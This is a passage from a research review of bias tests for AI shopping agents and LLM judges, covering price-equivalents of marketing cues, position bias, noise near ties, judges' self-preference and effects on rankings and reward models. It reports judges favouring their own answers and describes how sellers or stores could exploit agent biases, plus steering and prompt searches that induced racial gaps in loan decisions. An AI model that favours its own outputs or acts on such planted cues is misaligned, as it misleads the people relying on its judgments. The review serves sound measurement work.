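| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |

The messages swayed o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, mainly when the products were matched, while Claude Sonnet 4 was already easy to sway when they differed. A test with only matched products would have made the two models look about equally biased, but Claude was almost five times as easy to sway in choices between ordinary products. The human participants, whom the researchers tested only at the first stage, shifted by 9.9 points, slightly more than o3.

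Some of o3's increase would occur even if the messages' pull stayed constant, because a cue changes few choices when one product is already the clear favorite. The first stage also used different pairs of products from the other two stages. The figures therefore show how much the messages affected each kind of choice, but they can't establish that the pull became stronger.

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents decide in steps, looking at ratings first, then price if the ratings are equal, and messages last. They found that price mattered much more to most models when the ratings were equal. With Llama 4 Maverick, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 points when the ratings differed and by 93 points when they were equal. In a separate experiment, a large price advantage helped a product only a little more than a modest one. If agents strictly decided in steps,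 cues would have no price-equivalent, because any discount would outweigh a cue ranked below price and no discount would outweigh one ranked above it. GPT-4o's results with matched products don't fit a strict rule, because the premium that canceled each cue varied from under 2% to over 20%. A looser version might still describe some models, and researchers can check by looking at the whole curve instead of just the crossing.

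A cue can also stop working when all the invented brands use it. Chu and Hou added a claim about a clinical trial to one invented brand in a list of ten identical products, and the real brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands made the same claim, it no longer distinguished them from one another, and the models went back to the familiar brand, whose share recovered to 93.8%. But an invented brand that dropped the claim on its own would still lose out, because in 1,414 trials where only some invented brands made it, the models never recommended one without it.

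### How many stars is a cue worth?

Researchers can also measure a bias in ratings instead of price. Chu and Hou gave an invented brand a clinical-trial claim, which said that board-certified dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effects. With this claim, the brand beat an otherwise identical real one in 73.3% of paired choices. Chu and Hou value the claim at about 0.17 stars, the rating advantage that would have produced the same rate in the earlier experiment.

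This conversion is fragile because the curve for ratings is nearly flat at that height and never rises above 77%, however large the rating advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the claim's success rate runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end corresponds to an advantage of about 0.09 stars, but no rating advantage corresponds to the upper end.

The average also describes the individual models poorly. Claude chose the option with the claim 55% of the time, more often than it chose an option with any of the tested rating advantages. GPT-4o mini chose the option with the claim 69% of the time, but this was less often than it chose an option with the smallest rating advantage, 0.1 stars.

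Another problem is that Chu and Hou measured the claim and the ratings in separate experiments and never tested them against each other in the same choice. If a claim makes a model less responsive to ratings, as the best-seller claim did with prices, cancelling its effect could take a rating advantage of far more than 0.17 stars. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the price of the product that carries the cue.

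Allouah and colleagues' store varied badges and ratings in the same choices, so dividing the badge's coefficient by the ratings coefficient gives the badge's value in stars. An Overall Pick badge was worth 0.10 stars for GPT-4.1, 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it gave ratings more weight than the other two models did. A small star equivalent can therefore reflect a weak badge effect or strong sensitivity to ratings, and price equivalents have the same ambiguity with sensitivity to price.

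### The price of first place

A place in the list can have a price too. Buecheler and colleagues showed each model two identical products without any cue and raised the price of the first until the model chose it half the time. At equal prices, all seven models chose the first product nearly every time, but the premiums that canceled this preference were very different:

| Model | Premium that cancels first place |
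|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80% |

First position was a tie-breaker for the first four models, though the estimate for Claude Haiku is uncertain (its confidence interval reaches 11%). For the last two models, no price in the test was high enough to cancel the effect of first position.

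Being listed first is worth more when the product also carries a strong cue. When a product carried the claim of 10,000 customers, it took a price premium of 16.2% to cancel GPT-4o's preference for it if it was listed first, and 10.1% if it was listed second. That is a difference of about six percentage points, whereas first place without the claim was worth only 1%. This is probably because GPT-4o responded less to price when the claim was present, so it took a larger price difference to cancel the same advantage in position.

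The effect was more extreme for Jev, a typed decision model. Jev still chose a product with the claim of 100,000 customers at a 26% premium when that product came first, but stopped choosing it at 4.2% when it came second. The overall price-equivalent of 15.4% doesn't describe either case.

Position was worth much more among eight different products. Moving a product from the bottom row of Allouah and colleagues' store to the top offset a price increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position left these effects largely in place. When the researchers also told them that the user was price sensitive, the price increase that the top row could offset fell to 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, and Gemini slightly favored the bottom row.

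These values can change without warning. The Gemini figure comes from early August 2025. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in late September with a model of the same name, the top row was worth 40%.

Sellers control their own descriptions, but the store decides the order in which products are listed. A store that sells its top positions could therefore charge sellers to benefit from an agent's bias toward those positions, and customers would have no reason to suspect it.

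### When is an endorsement honest evidence?

A positive price-equivalent doesn't prove that a model has made a mistake. If headphones recommended by experts are worth, on average, 20% more than others with the same specifications, an agent that can't try them should accept a premium of up to 20%, and GPT-4o's 19.8% would be about right. If they are worth only 5% more on average, most of that premium is bias. Deciding between these cases requires data on how much better recommended products are, which none of the four studies collected.

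GPT-4o's response to a coffee machine recommendation depended on who made it. The price-equivalent was 21.6% for coffee experts but only 1.9% for audio experts. This suggests that GPT-4o treats a relevant endorsement as evidence, though it doesn't establish that GPT-4o gives the endorsement the right weight.

The source of an endorsement also matters. A store can award an Overall Pick badge by consistent rules, while any seller can write that experts recommend a product. Allouah and colleagues assigned their badges at random, so the badges carried no information, but the agents couldn't know that, and a sensible shopper might have made the same choices.

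Relying on Chu and Hou's clinical trials is harder to excuse because the researchers invented them and the models couldn't check them. A careful agent should give little weight to a claim that is easy to fake. Claude may have done this to some extent, since the invented brand won 55% of choices with a moderate version of the claim but only 9% with a more extravagant version that added a Stanford laboratory and an award. With GPT-4o mini, the extravagant version worked better than the moderate one, and the brand won 92.5% of choices.

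Some of Cherep and colleagues' messages change the offer itself. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, free shipping saves money, and a final sale with no returns is a disadvantage. It is reasonable to prefer two packs of cookies for the price of one, but most people have less use for a second virtual-reality headset. When prices and ratings were equal, the free item shifted choices by 58 points for consumable goods and 49 points for durable ones. The small difference suggests that agents paid too little attention to whether anyone needs two. An average over all ten messages mixes such mistakes with sound decisions.

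Describing the same fact in two ways avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody has to work out how much an endorsement is worth. At equal prices, an unbiased agent should choose each product half the time, so the price-equivalent of the wording should be zero. GPT-4o passed two tests of this kind, showing no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers," or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. It failed badly when one product was described with a 90% keep rate and the other with the equivalent 10% return rate.

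That framing had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, while Claude Sonnet accepted a premium of 7.6% and Claude Haiku 9.3%. Because the two sentences give identical numbers, this effect is much harder to explain as rational than the effect of an expert recommendation. Still, mentioning returns could hint at a problem, so the sentences may not convey exactly the same thing.

A model can also pass one such test and fail another. Jev's choices didn't depend on the difference between keeping and returning, but when two pairs of headphones cost the same, Jev chose the pair rated 4.8 out of 5 over the pair rated 9.6 out of 10 only 21% of the time.

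## How can bias be told apart from noise when options are nearly equal?

Making two options close in quality makes a cue's effect easier to see, but it also makes a judge's answers less predictable. Some of the apparent bias in a narrow-gap test might therefore be random error. Brocai and Becker give the theoretical basis for this objection. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two nearly equal options each win about half the time, so a judge can be expected to contradict itself on such a pair.

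Whether noise can be mistaken for bias depends on what the test counts. If a judge picks the better option with probability p, and each answer is independent, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 3.5% when p is 98.2%, but 50% when the options are equal. A test that adds a cue and counts changed verdicts would find changes in half of ties even if the cue had no effect.

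Counting the direction of the changes avoids this problem. Random errors favor each option equally often, so they make an estimate less precise without pushing it toward either option. In 100 choices between equal options, an unbiased judge picks the one with the cue 50 times, give or take 5. A cue with a pull of 1 raises that to about 73, which is more than chance is likely to produce.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a Black or white applicant. The decision differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the white applicant in 12 of them and only the Black applicant in 10, roughly the even split chance would produce. By contrast, a CEO's recommendation changed 27 of GPT-4o's hiring choices, all in favor of the recommended candidate.

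The direction of the contradictions also weakens the objection. Most contradictions in Brocai and Becker's data occur on close pairs, but many aren't random. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict on two school texts changed with their order, it had picked whichever text came first in 97% of cases. With student essays, it did so in only 3% of cases and otherwise picked whichever came second. Noise would have produced a figure near 50%. GPT-5.4-nano came closer to that on the school texts, at 61%.

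### Four ways to score 50%

A judge that always picks the first option scores 50% under counterbalancing, and so does one that guesses. Swapping the order and repeating the prompt separate them:

| Judge | Score over both orders | Same option after a swap | Same answer to a repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks the first option 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 68% |
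| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer option | 50% | 100% | 100% |

(The last row assumes that length is unrelated to quality.)

If a judge ignores the content and picks the first option with probability f, it gives the same answer twice with probability f² + (1 − f)² when the order stays the same. When the order is swapped, it picks the same option both times with probability 2f(1 − f). These probabilities are equal only when f = 1/2, meaning the judge guesses at random, and the difference between them grows as f moves away from 1/2.

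The judge in the last row passes both checks perfectly, although its choices have nothing to do with quality. Only a test that varies length separately, such as one with minimal pairs, would expose it.

### What repeated trials can remove

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, to measure how much their verdicts vary. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The flip rate, which is the share of trials that went against a judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but most of the instability came from a minority of questions. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the questions, while the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

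A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability. For the 15 least stable questions, 15 trials gave only a 90% probability, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. These figures measure whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is right.

The 13.6% flip rate probably isn't all chance, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% without any randomness of its own. At a temperature of zero, which should make a model's output nearly fixed, the average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but one question still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan suspects that small variations in how the provider runs the model caused this. If the order was random in those trials too, a habit of choosing by position would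 also produce a 50% rate.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) isolates noise by repeating identical prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Some randomness therefore remains even when the order is fixed. Newer judges also show some randomness, as the five ordinary 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on everyday user questions.

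Repeating a question averages out this randomness but not the bias, and taking a majority vote can make the bias look stronger. If two options are equal and one has a cue with a pull of 1, that option wins 73% of single trials. It wins 95% of verdicts when each verdict is the majority of 11 independent trials. A test of bias should therefore keep the share of trials that each option wins, not just the winner.

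Voting also cannot remove the effects of the prompt or the choice of judge. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions.

Repeats also make it possible to subtract the verdict changes that happen without a cue, as Lukassen and colleagues do. The median typed decision model was more robust than the median 2026 judge in eight of 11 tests when measured by the raw share of unchanged verdicts, but in only three after the subtraction. The 2026 judges had looked less robust partly because they changed more verdicts at random.

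However, the subtraction can miss a large bias when the options are nearly tied. Suppose a judge picks each option half the time, and a cue raises one option's share to 73%. An answer given with the cue differs from one given without it 50% of the time, as often as two answers given without the cue differ from each other, so the corrected measure is zero. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can understate bias, and their judges were consistent enough for this to matter little. For a noisier judge, the share of choices that go to the option with the cue is a safer measure.

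### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is especially hard to identify because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the study controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad, no sign of self-preference remained.

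Questions with known answers remove most of this problem, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one has clearly made a mistake. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the questions a model gets wrong are usually hard for it. Its verdicts on them may be close to guesses, and a judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time.

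They therefore compare each such vote with a baseline:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer was wrong and a second model's answer was right.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that the judge votes for that.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

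If the judge is only confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about the same. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply right, other AI models decide which answer is worse. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
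| Qwen2.5 3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. About half of the results (51%) remained statistically significant.

The 10.4% average understates how much self-preference remains in the judges that have it, because it includes judges that preferred other models' wrong answers to their own. Those judges count as reductions of more than 100%, which offset the self-preference that remains in others. Among the results that stayed significant, about a quarter of the original figure remained on average. On the exam questions, the excess also grew with each increase in Qwen model size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

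Even this remainder may not be favoritism. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer will still rate that answer as correct when it acts as the judge, whoever wrote it. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, which is more than chance. If the third model had chosen a different wrong option, Llama would prefer its own because it judged that option correct. Restricting the baseline to models that chose the same wrong option would test this. The baseline could also remove some real favoritism, since the third model may come from the judge's own family and benefit from the same bias.

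### The case for a real effect

Roytburg and colleagues don't deny that self-preference exists, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found it with different controls in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

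On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but none was higher than 1.5 and only two were clearly above 1. This difference fits the explanation that judges repeat their own misunderstandings. A model that misread a programming problem may misread it again when checking its code, but an instruction to avoid commas is hard to misunderstand. GPT-5's ratio is probably also large because it rarely passed other models' faulty code, which makes the denominator very small.

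Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for item difficulty and judge quality. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria one at a time. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

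*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds the same tendency in newer models ranking medical answers. On average, the eight judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first, with effects ranging from 0.32 to 2.94. The size of the effect didn't follow the quality of the judge's answers. Claude Opus performed best overall but had the fourth-largest effect, while the two GPT judges had the largest. However, the order of the judges by effect size changed when the study measured self-preference by scores or win rates instead of ranks.

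### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from capability by matching answers on quality, instead of using answers that the judge got wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

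Yang and colleagues had each of 20 judges compare its own answers with equally good answers from other models, showing each pair in both orders. They counted how often the judge picked its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written only by other models. For the baseline, they designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times.

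Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

A difference of zero can be misleading, as with Llama 3.2 3B, which picked its own answer both times in 0.7% of pairs and had a baseline of 0.7%. A judge that guessed would pick its own answer both times in 25% of pairs, so Llama must have been choosing almost entirely by position. It had no measurable self-preference because it hardly ever had a stable preference. Yang and colleagues check for this kind of failure separately by requiring a judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs whose scores differ by 2.5 points or more.

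As they define it, the baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they write that it does. The baseline includes every pair twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge prefers the longer answer, that counts in favor of one target and against the other, so the baseline is half the judge's consistency, whatever the judge's tastes. A judge that always picked the longer answer, and always wrote the longest one, would choose its own answer 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%. It would appear strongly self-preferring even if it couldn't identify its own answers.

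The quality matching is rough too. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. This mostly adds noise, but if both scorers undervalue something that a judge does well, the judge's justified preference for its own answers will look like bias.

The baseline of Roytburg and colleagues also doesn't remove the judge's preference for its own style. Someone ranking models may not care whether the judge prefers its own style or its own authorship, since both inflate the judge's own results. The difference matters for the claim that models recognize and reward themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) takes a step toward separating the two by recording how predictable each answer's wording is to the judge and checking whether that accounts for the judge's preference for models from its own family.

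Together, the studies provide evidence that some models favor their own answers on some tasks, but raw votes greatly exaggerate this bias. A model's bias can also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own answers in Yang and colleagues' test, but when checking code in Pombal and colleagues' study, it was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models.

### Reading probabilities instead of verdicts

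Verdicts near a tie are noisy because each one is a single draw from the judge's probabilities. Some models make those probabilities available, so if the verdict is one letter, a single query gives the chances of A and B. These probabilities can reveal a shift that leaves the verdict unchanged. For example, a cue might lower the chance of A from 90% to 60%. A judge that always gives its more likely answer picks A both times, even though the log-odds of A have fallen from 2.2 to 0.4.

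Probabilities can also separate a position habit from a preference. Let d be the judge's preference for option A in log-odds and c the pull of first place:

log-odds of A when it comes first = d + c

log-odds of A when it comes second = d − c

Half the sum of the two log-odds is d, the preference for A, and half their difference is c, the bias toward the first option. If the judge has a 90% chance of picking A when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4, so d is 0.9 and c is 1.3. The judge clearly prefers A, even though its two verdicts contradict each other and would normally count as a tie.

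Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used a similar method, averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this raised accuracy on one benchmark from 56.7% to 73.1%, compared with picking a verdict in each order and then combining them. Many of the contradictory verdicts had contained useful information. (A tie earned half a point, so part of the gain came from replacing ties with right answers.)

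The method works less well when a judge explains its reasoning first. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, writing an explanation first cut the standard deviation of its probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation nearly settles the verdict before the judge gives it, so the probability shows how firmly the verdict follows from that explanation but gives little indication of whether a second explanation would reach the same conclusion. Measuring that requires running the whole judgment again.

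### Do hidden shifts predict changed decisions?

In the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann limited Gemma to two answers, approve or deny, and compared the log-odds of approval across bands of credit scores. This is a stronger test than comparing approval rates alone because Gemma approved few applicants with low credit scores, so a small racial bias could lower their log-odds without changing any decisions. The researchers found no significant difference in log-odds between white and Black applicants, whose overall approval rates were also nearly the same, at 27.3% and 27.1%.

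The researchers did find that the names produced different patterns of activity inside the model. When they added a greatly enlarged copy of that difference to the middle of the network, the model denied nearly all of the white applicants it had approved before. An automated search also found prompts that created a racial gap. With one of them, Gemma approved 37.6% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. That prompt included an instruction to consider the applicant's name, however, so Gemma was partly following instructions. Someone could use the internal difference to change the model's decisions, but it didn't predict biased decisions under the ordinary prompt.

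A shift in the output probabilities is more closely connected to decisions. If a judge gives its likelier answer, a pull of 0.5 against that answer overturns verdicts that started between 50% and 62%. The same pull lowers a verdict that started at 90% to about 84%, which does not change the decision. To predict how many decisions a cue will change, researchers need to know the size of the shift and how many cases start close to even.

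Lukassen and colleagues found that with citations, emotional tone, claims about what most people prefer, and changes in order, the median typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. This happened about as often as the verdict changed. These shifts were too large to be noise, because repeating the same prompt moved the median model's probability by only 0.003. Across all the cues, each extra 0.1 of initial confidence roughly halved the odds that the verdict would change.

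Some systems use the judge's probability directly, for example as a reward when training another model. In these systems, a cue that shifts the probability affects the result even if it never changes which option the judge prefers.

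## Which gaps should a test cover, and do errors near a tie matter?

Picking the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. An employer who hires someone slightly worse than the best candidate, for example, loses almost nothing. A test built from near-ties may therefore make a harmless quirk look like a serious fault.

Brocai and Becker make the most careful version of this argument, for judges that rank texts. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but made their errors at different gaps. Judges that made more of their errors on distant pairs, those far apart in quality, reproduced the human ranking less well. Real judges showed a similar pattern. Across six judges and two sets of texts, how well a judge ranked the texts had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B gave the same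 verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models ranked the texts about equally well. The correlations rest on only twelve data points, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

### Expected loss

Whether near-tie errors matter depends on how often they happen and what each one costs. Expected loss combines the two:

expected loss = sum over all gaps of (frequency of the gap × error rate at that gap × gap)

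In the BiasRecBench hiring test, the CEO's recommendation raised GPT-4o's error rate from 15.0% to 26.5% when the gap was one criterion. Each error at that gap loses one criterion, so the recommendation added an average loss of 0.115 criteria per choice. At a gap of two, the observed accuracy didn't fall, but the predicted accuracy of 97.0% would mean a rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 3.0%. Each of those errors loses two criteria, so the added loss would be 0.03 criteria per choice. On that prediction, the recommendation adds almost four times as much loss at the narrower gap, even though each error there loses half as much.

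The objection is right about exact ties. In the table, the invented judge from the start has a sensitivity of 2 per criterion, and the weaker candidate has an endorsement with a pull of 1.5.

| Gap in criteria | Choices shifted by the endorsement, in points | Added loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 25.8 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

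The loss is small for very small and very large gaps. It is largest in between, where one option is clearly better but the judge still sometimes misses it. For a constant pull of 0.71, the estimate for GPT-4o, the added loss per choice peaks where accuracy without the recommendation is about 85%, which is GPT-4o's accuracy at the narrow gap. If the pull is constant, then, the narrow-gap test measures GPT-4o near the point where the recommendation does the most harm per choice, so it doesn't exaggerate that harm by using trivial differences.

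To add up the loss over all gaps, we need to know how often each gap occurs. Of Brocai and Becker's random pairs of student essays, 28% had the same grade, 45% were one grade apart and 27% were further apart. If gaps between job candidates had the same frequencies, and we treated every gap above one as two, the recommendation would add about 0.06 criteria of loss per choice. About 86% of that loss would come from pairs with a gap of one. Real shortlists probably have narrower gaps than random pairs, because someone has already removed the weak candidates.

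### How common are near-ties?

The best data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind BiasRecBench) examined three sets of these votes, covering text, search and images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

Many of those draws are probably harmless. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models may have given the right answer. Draws had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were, so pairing equally rated models is a poor way to get equally good answers.

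Voters' standards also change. Arena lets people vote that both answers are bad, which can hide a real difference between them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same throughout, and about 17% of the votes were "both are bad". For 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so an estimate of how often people reject both options soon goes out of date.

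Near-ties between whole systems are common at the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026 the best models of four companies had Arena ratings between 1,481 and 1,503. By the Elo formula used in chess, the first would beat the fourth in only about 53% of decisive votes.

None of these figures covers hiring or shopping. Someone testing a shopping agent would need a log of the products it actually compares.

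Wide gaps can also be hard to judge. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare scientific candidates by a property with a known value. The model was near chance on close pairs and right only about 65% of the time on the widest gaps. A 35% error rate at a gap ten times as wide loses seven times as much quality, on average, as guessing at the narrow gap. In a task like that, most of the loss could come from wide gaps, and a test limited to near-ties would miss it.

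### Who bears the loss?

Expected loss, as defined above, counts only what the person making the choice loses. If two candidates are equally good, the employer loses nothing by hiring either, but the invented judge gives the endorsed one 82% of the jobs. Over many choices, random errors would spread the rejections evenly between endorsed and unendorsed candidates. A bias puts most of them on the same group, and adding more judges doesn't help if they share the bias.

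Some evidence suggests that judges tend to err on the same comparisons. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges reassess 4,000 Arena comparisons in which a person had picked a winner. Three cheap judges from different companies all disagreed with the person in 15.8% of the cases where all three picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each comparison had only one human vote, so some of the excess must come from voters with unusual tastes. The excess was smaller for pairs of systems where people more clearly preferred one.

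The direction of a bias also depends on the judge. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This bias helps a different model each time the judge changes. A preference for elaborate wording is more likely to add up across judges, though Xu and colleagues found it strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones.

Sellers create another problem because they can choose the gap. Buecheler and colleagues found that a best-seller claim was worth 12.9% of the price of headphones to GPT-4o. A seller who knew this could add the claim, raise the price by 10% and still win most sales against an otherwise equal product. The agent would treat the choice as close, but the buyer would overpay by 10%. The frequencies in the loss formula therefore depend on the bias, and data collected before sellers discover a cue will understate the losses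 it later causes.

### Ranking similar systems

Errors on individual answers can cancel out in a ranking. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows this for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare models on difficult prompts. In October 2026, Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as the judge under eight sets of instructions, keeping 500 prompts and two models' answers fixed. Yorke ran each set at least twice at a temperature of zero.

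Simply rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome (a win, a tie or a loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The rate was 43.4% where a separate run had shown no preference between the answers, and about 5% where it had shown a strong one. The overall score moved by only about a point out of 100. Of the 105 changes between the first two runs, 56 favored one model and 49 the other, so they nearly canceled. This is what Brocai and Becker's argument predicts. (The margin is GPT-4.1's own strength of preference, so it shows where the judge wavers rather than where the answers are equally good.)

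Changing the instructions had less balanced effects. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, 41.6% of outcomes changed, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the score fell by about 4 points. Across all seven alternatives, changes beyond those expected from reruns were most common at intermediate margins, not at zero. Subtracting the expected rerun changes may explain part of that pattern, because it hides shifts where reruns already change many outcomes.

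Even a one-point change matters when systems have similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three identical runs. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the human votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This shows how little evidence separates the leading models, but removing a few random votes might not have the same effect, because they chose the votes to have the largest effect on the ranking.

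In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of every nine pairs of neighboring leaderboard places were statistically indistinguishable. The judge contributed to this, but the main cause was the limited number of prompts in the benchmarks. The same models still took the top places in all ten runs. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

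More verdicts help only with some judges. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems where Arena voters preferred one system by at least 60 to 40. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' order on 22 of them with 25 verdicts each. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. If a judge's true win rate for the voters' preferred system is below one half, extra verdicts only make the wrong order look more certain. The voters may not be right, but a judge that fails to match them would still mislead someone using it to predict their preferences.

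*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 combinations of judge and scoring method on answers from 63 systems. Some combinations exaggerated the gaps between systems. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time, which in log-odds is a gap over one and a half times as wide. Judges whose scores came from the probability they gave to "yes" or "no" sometimes compressed the gaps.

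Exaggeration on its own preserves the order of the systems and makes close ones easier to separate. Judges that exaggerated more also tended to rank better, with a correlation of 0.55. Human votes may look less decisive partly because voters want different things. But if testers use a judge's win rates to set the quality gap, exaggeration could put pairs that people find close into a test labeled "wide".

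Favoring particular systems is worse because it changes their ranking. Most of the judges overrated the model Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges that varied more in how they treated different systems ranked them less accurately, with a correlation of −0.56.

Such a bias can outweigh a real difference. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), AI judges missed some small differences between good search systems. They also ranked every search system built on a language model above reference systems that had ranked higher under human judgments.

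### Training on a judge's preferences

A judge's bias on near-ties can do wider damage when its verdicts are used for training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a judge prefers, then train another model to produce answers with high rewards. Suppose many training pairs are equal in quality, and the judge picks the answer with attractive formatting 73% of the time. Quality can't explain those choices, so the reward model learns a bonus for formatting of about 1 in log-odds. It then gives that bonus to every formatted answer, including bad ones. If the judge had chosen at random on those pairs, the reward model wouldn't have learned the bonus from them.

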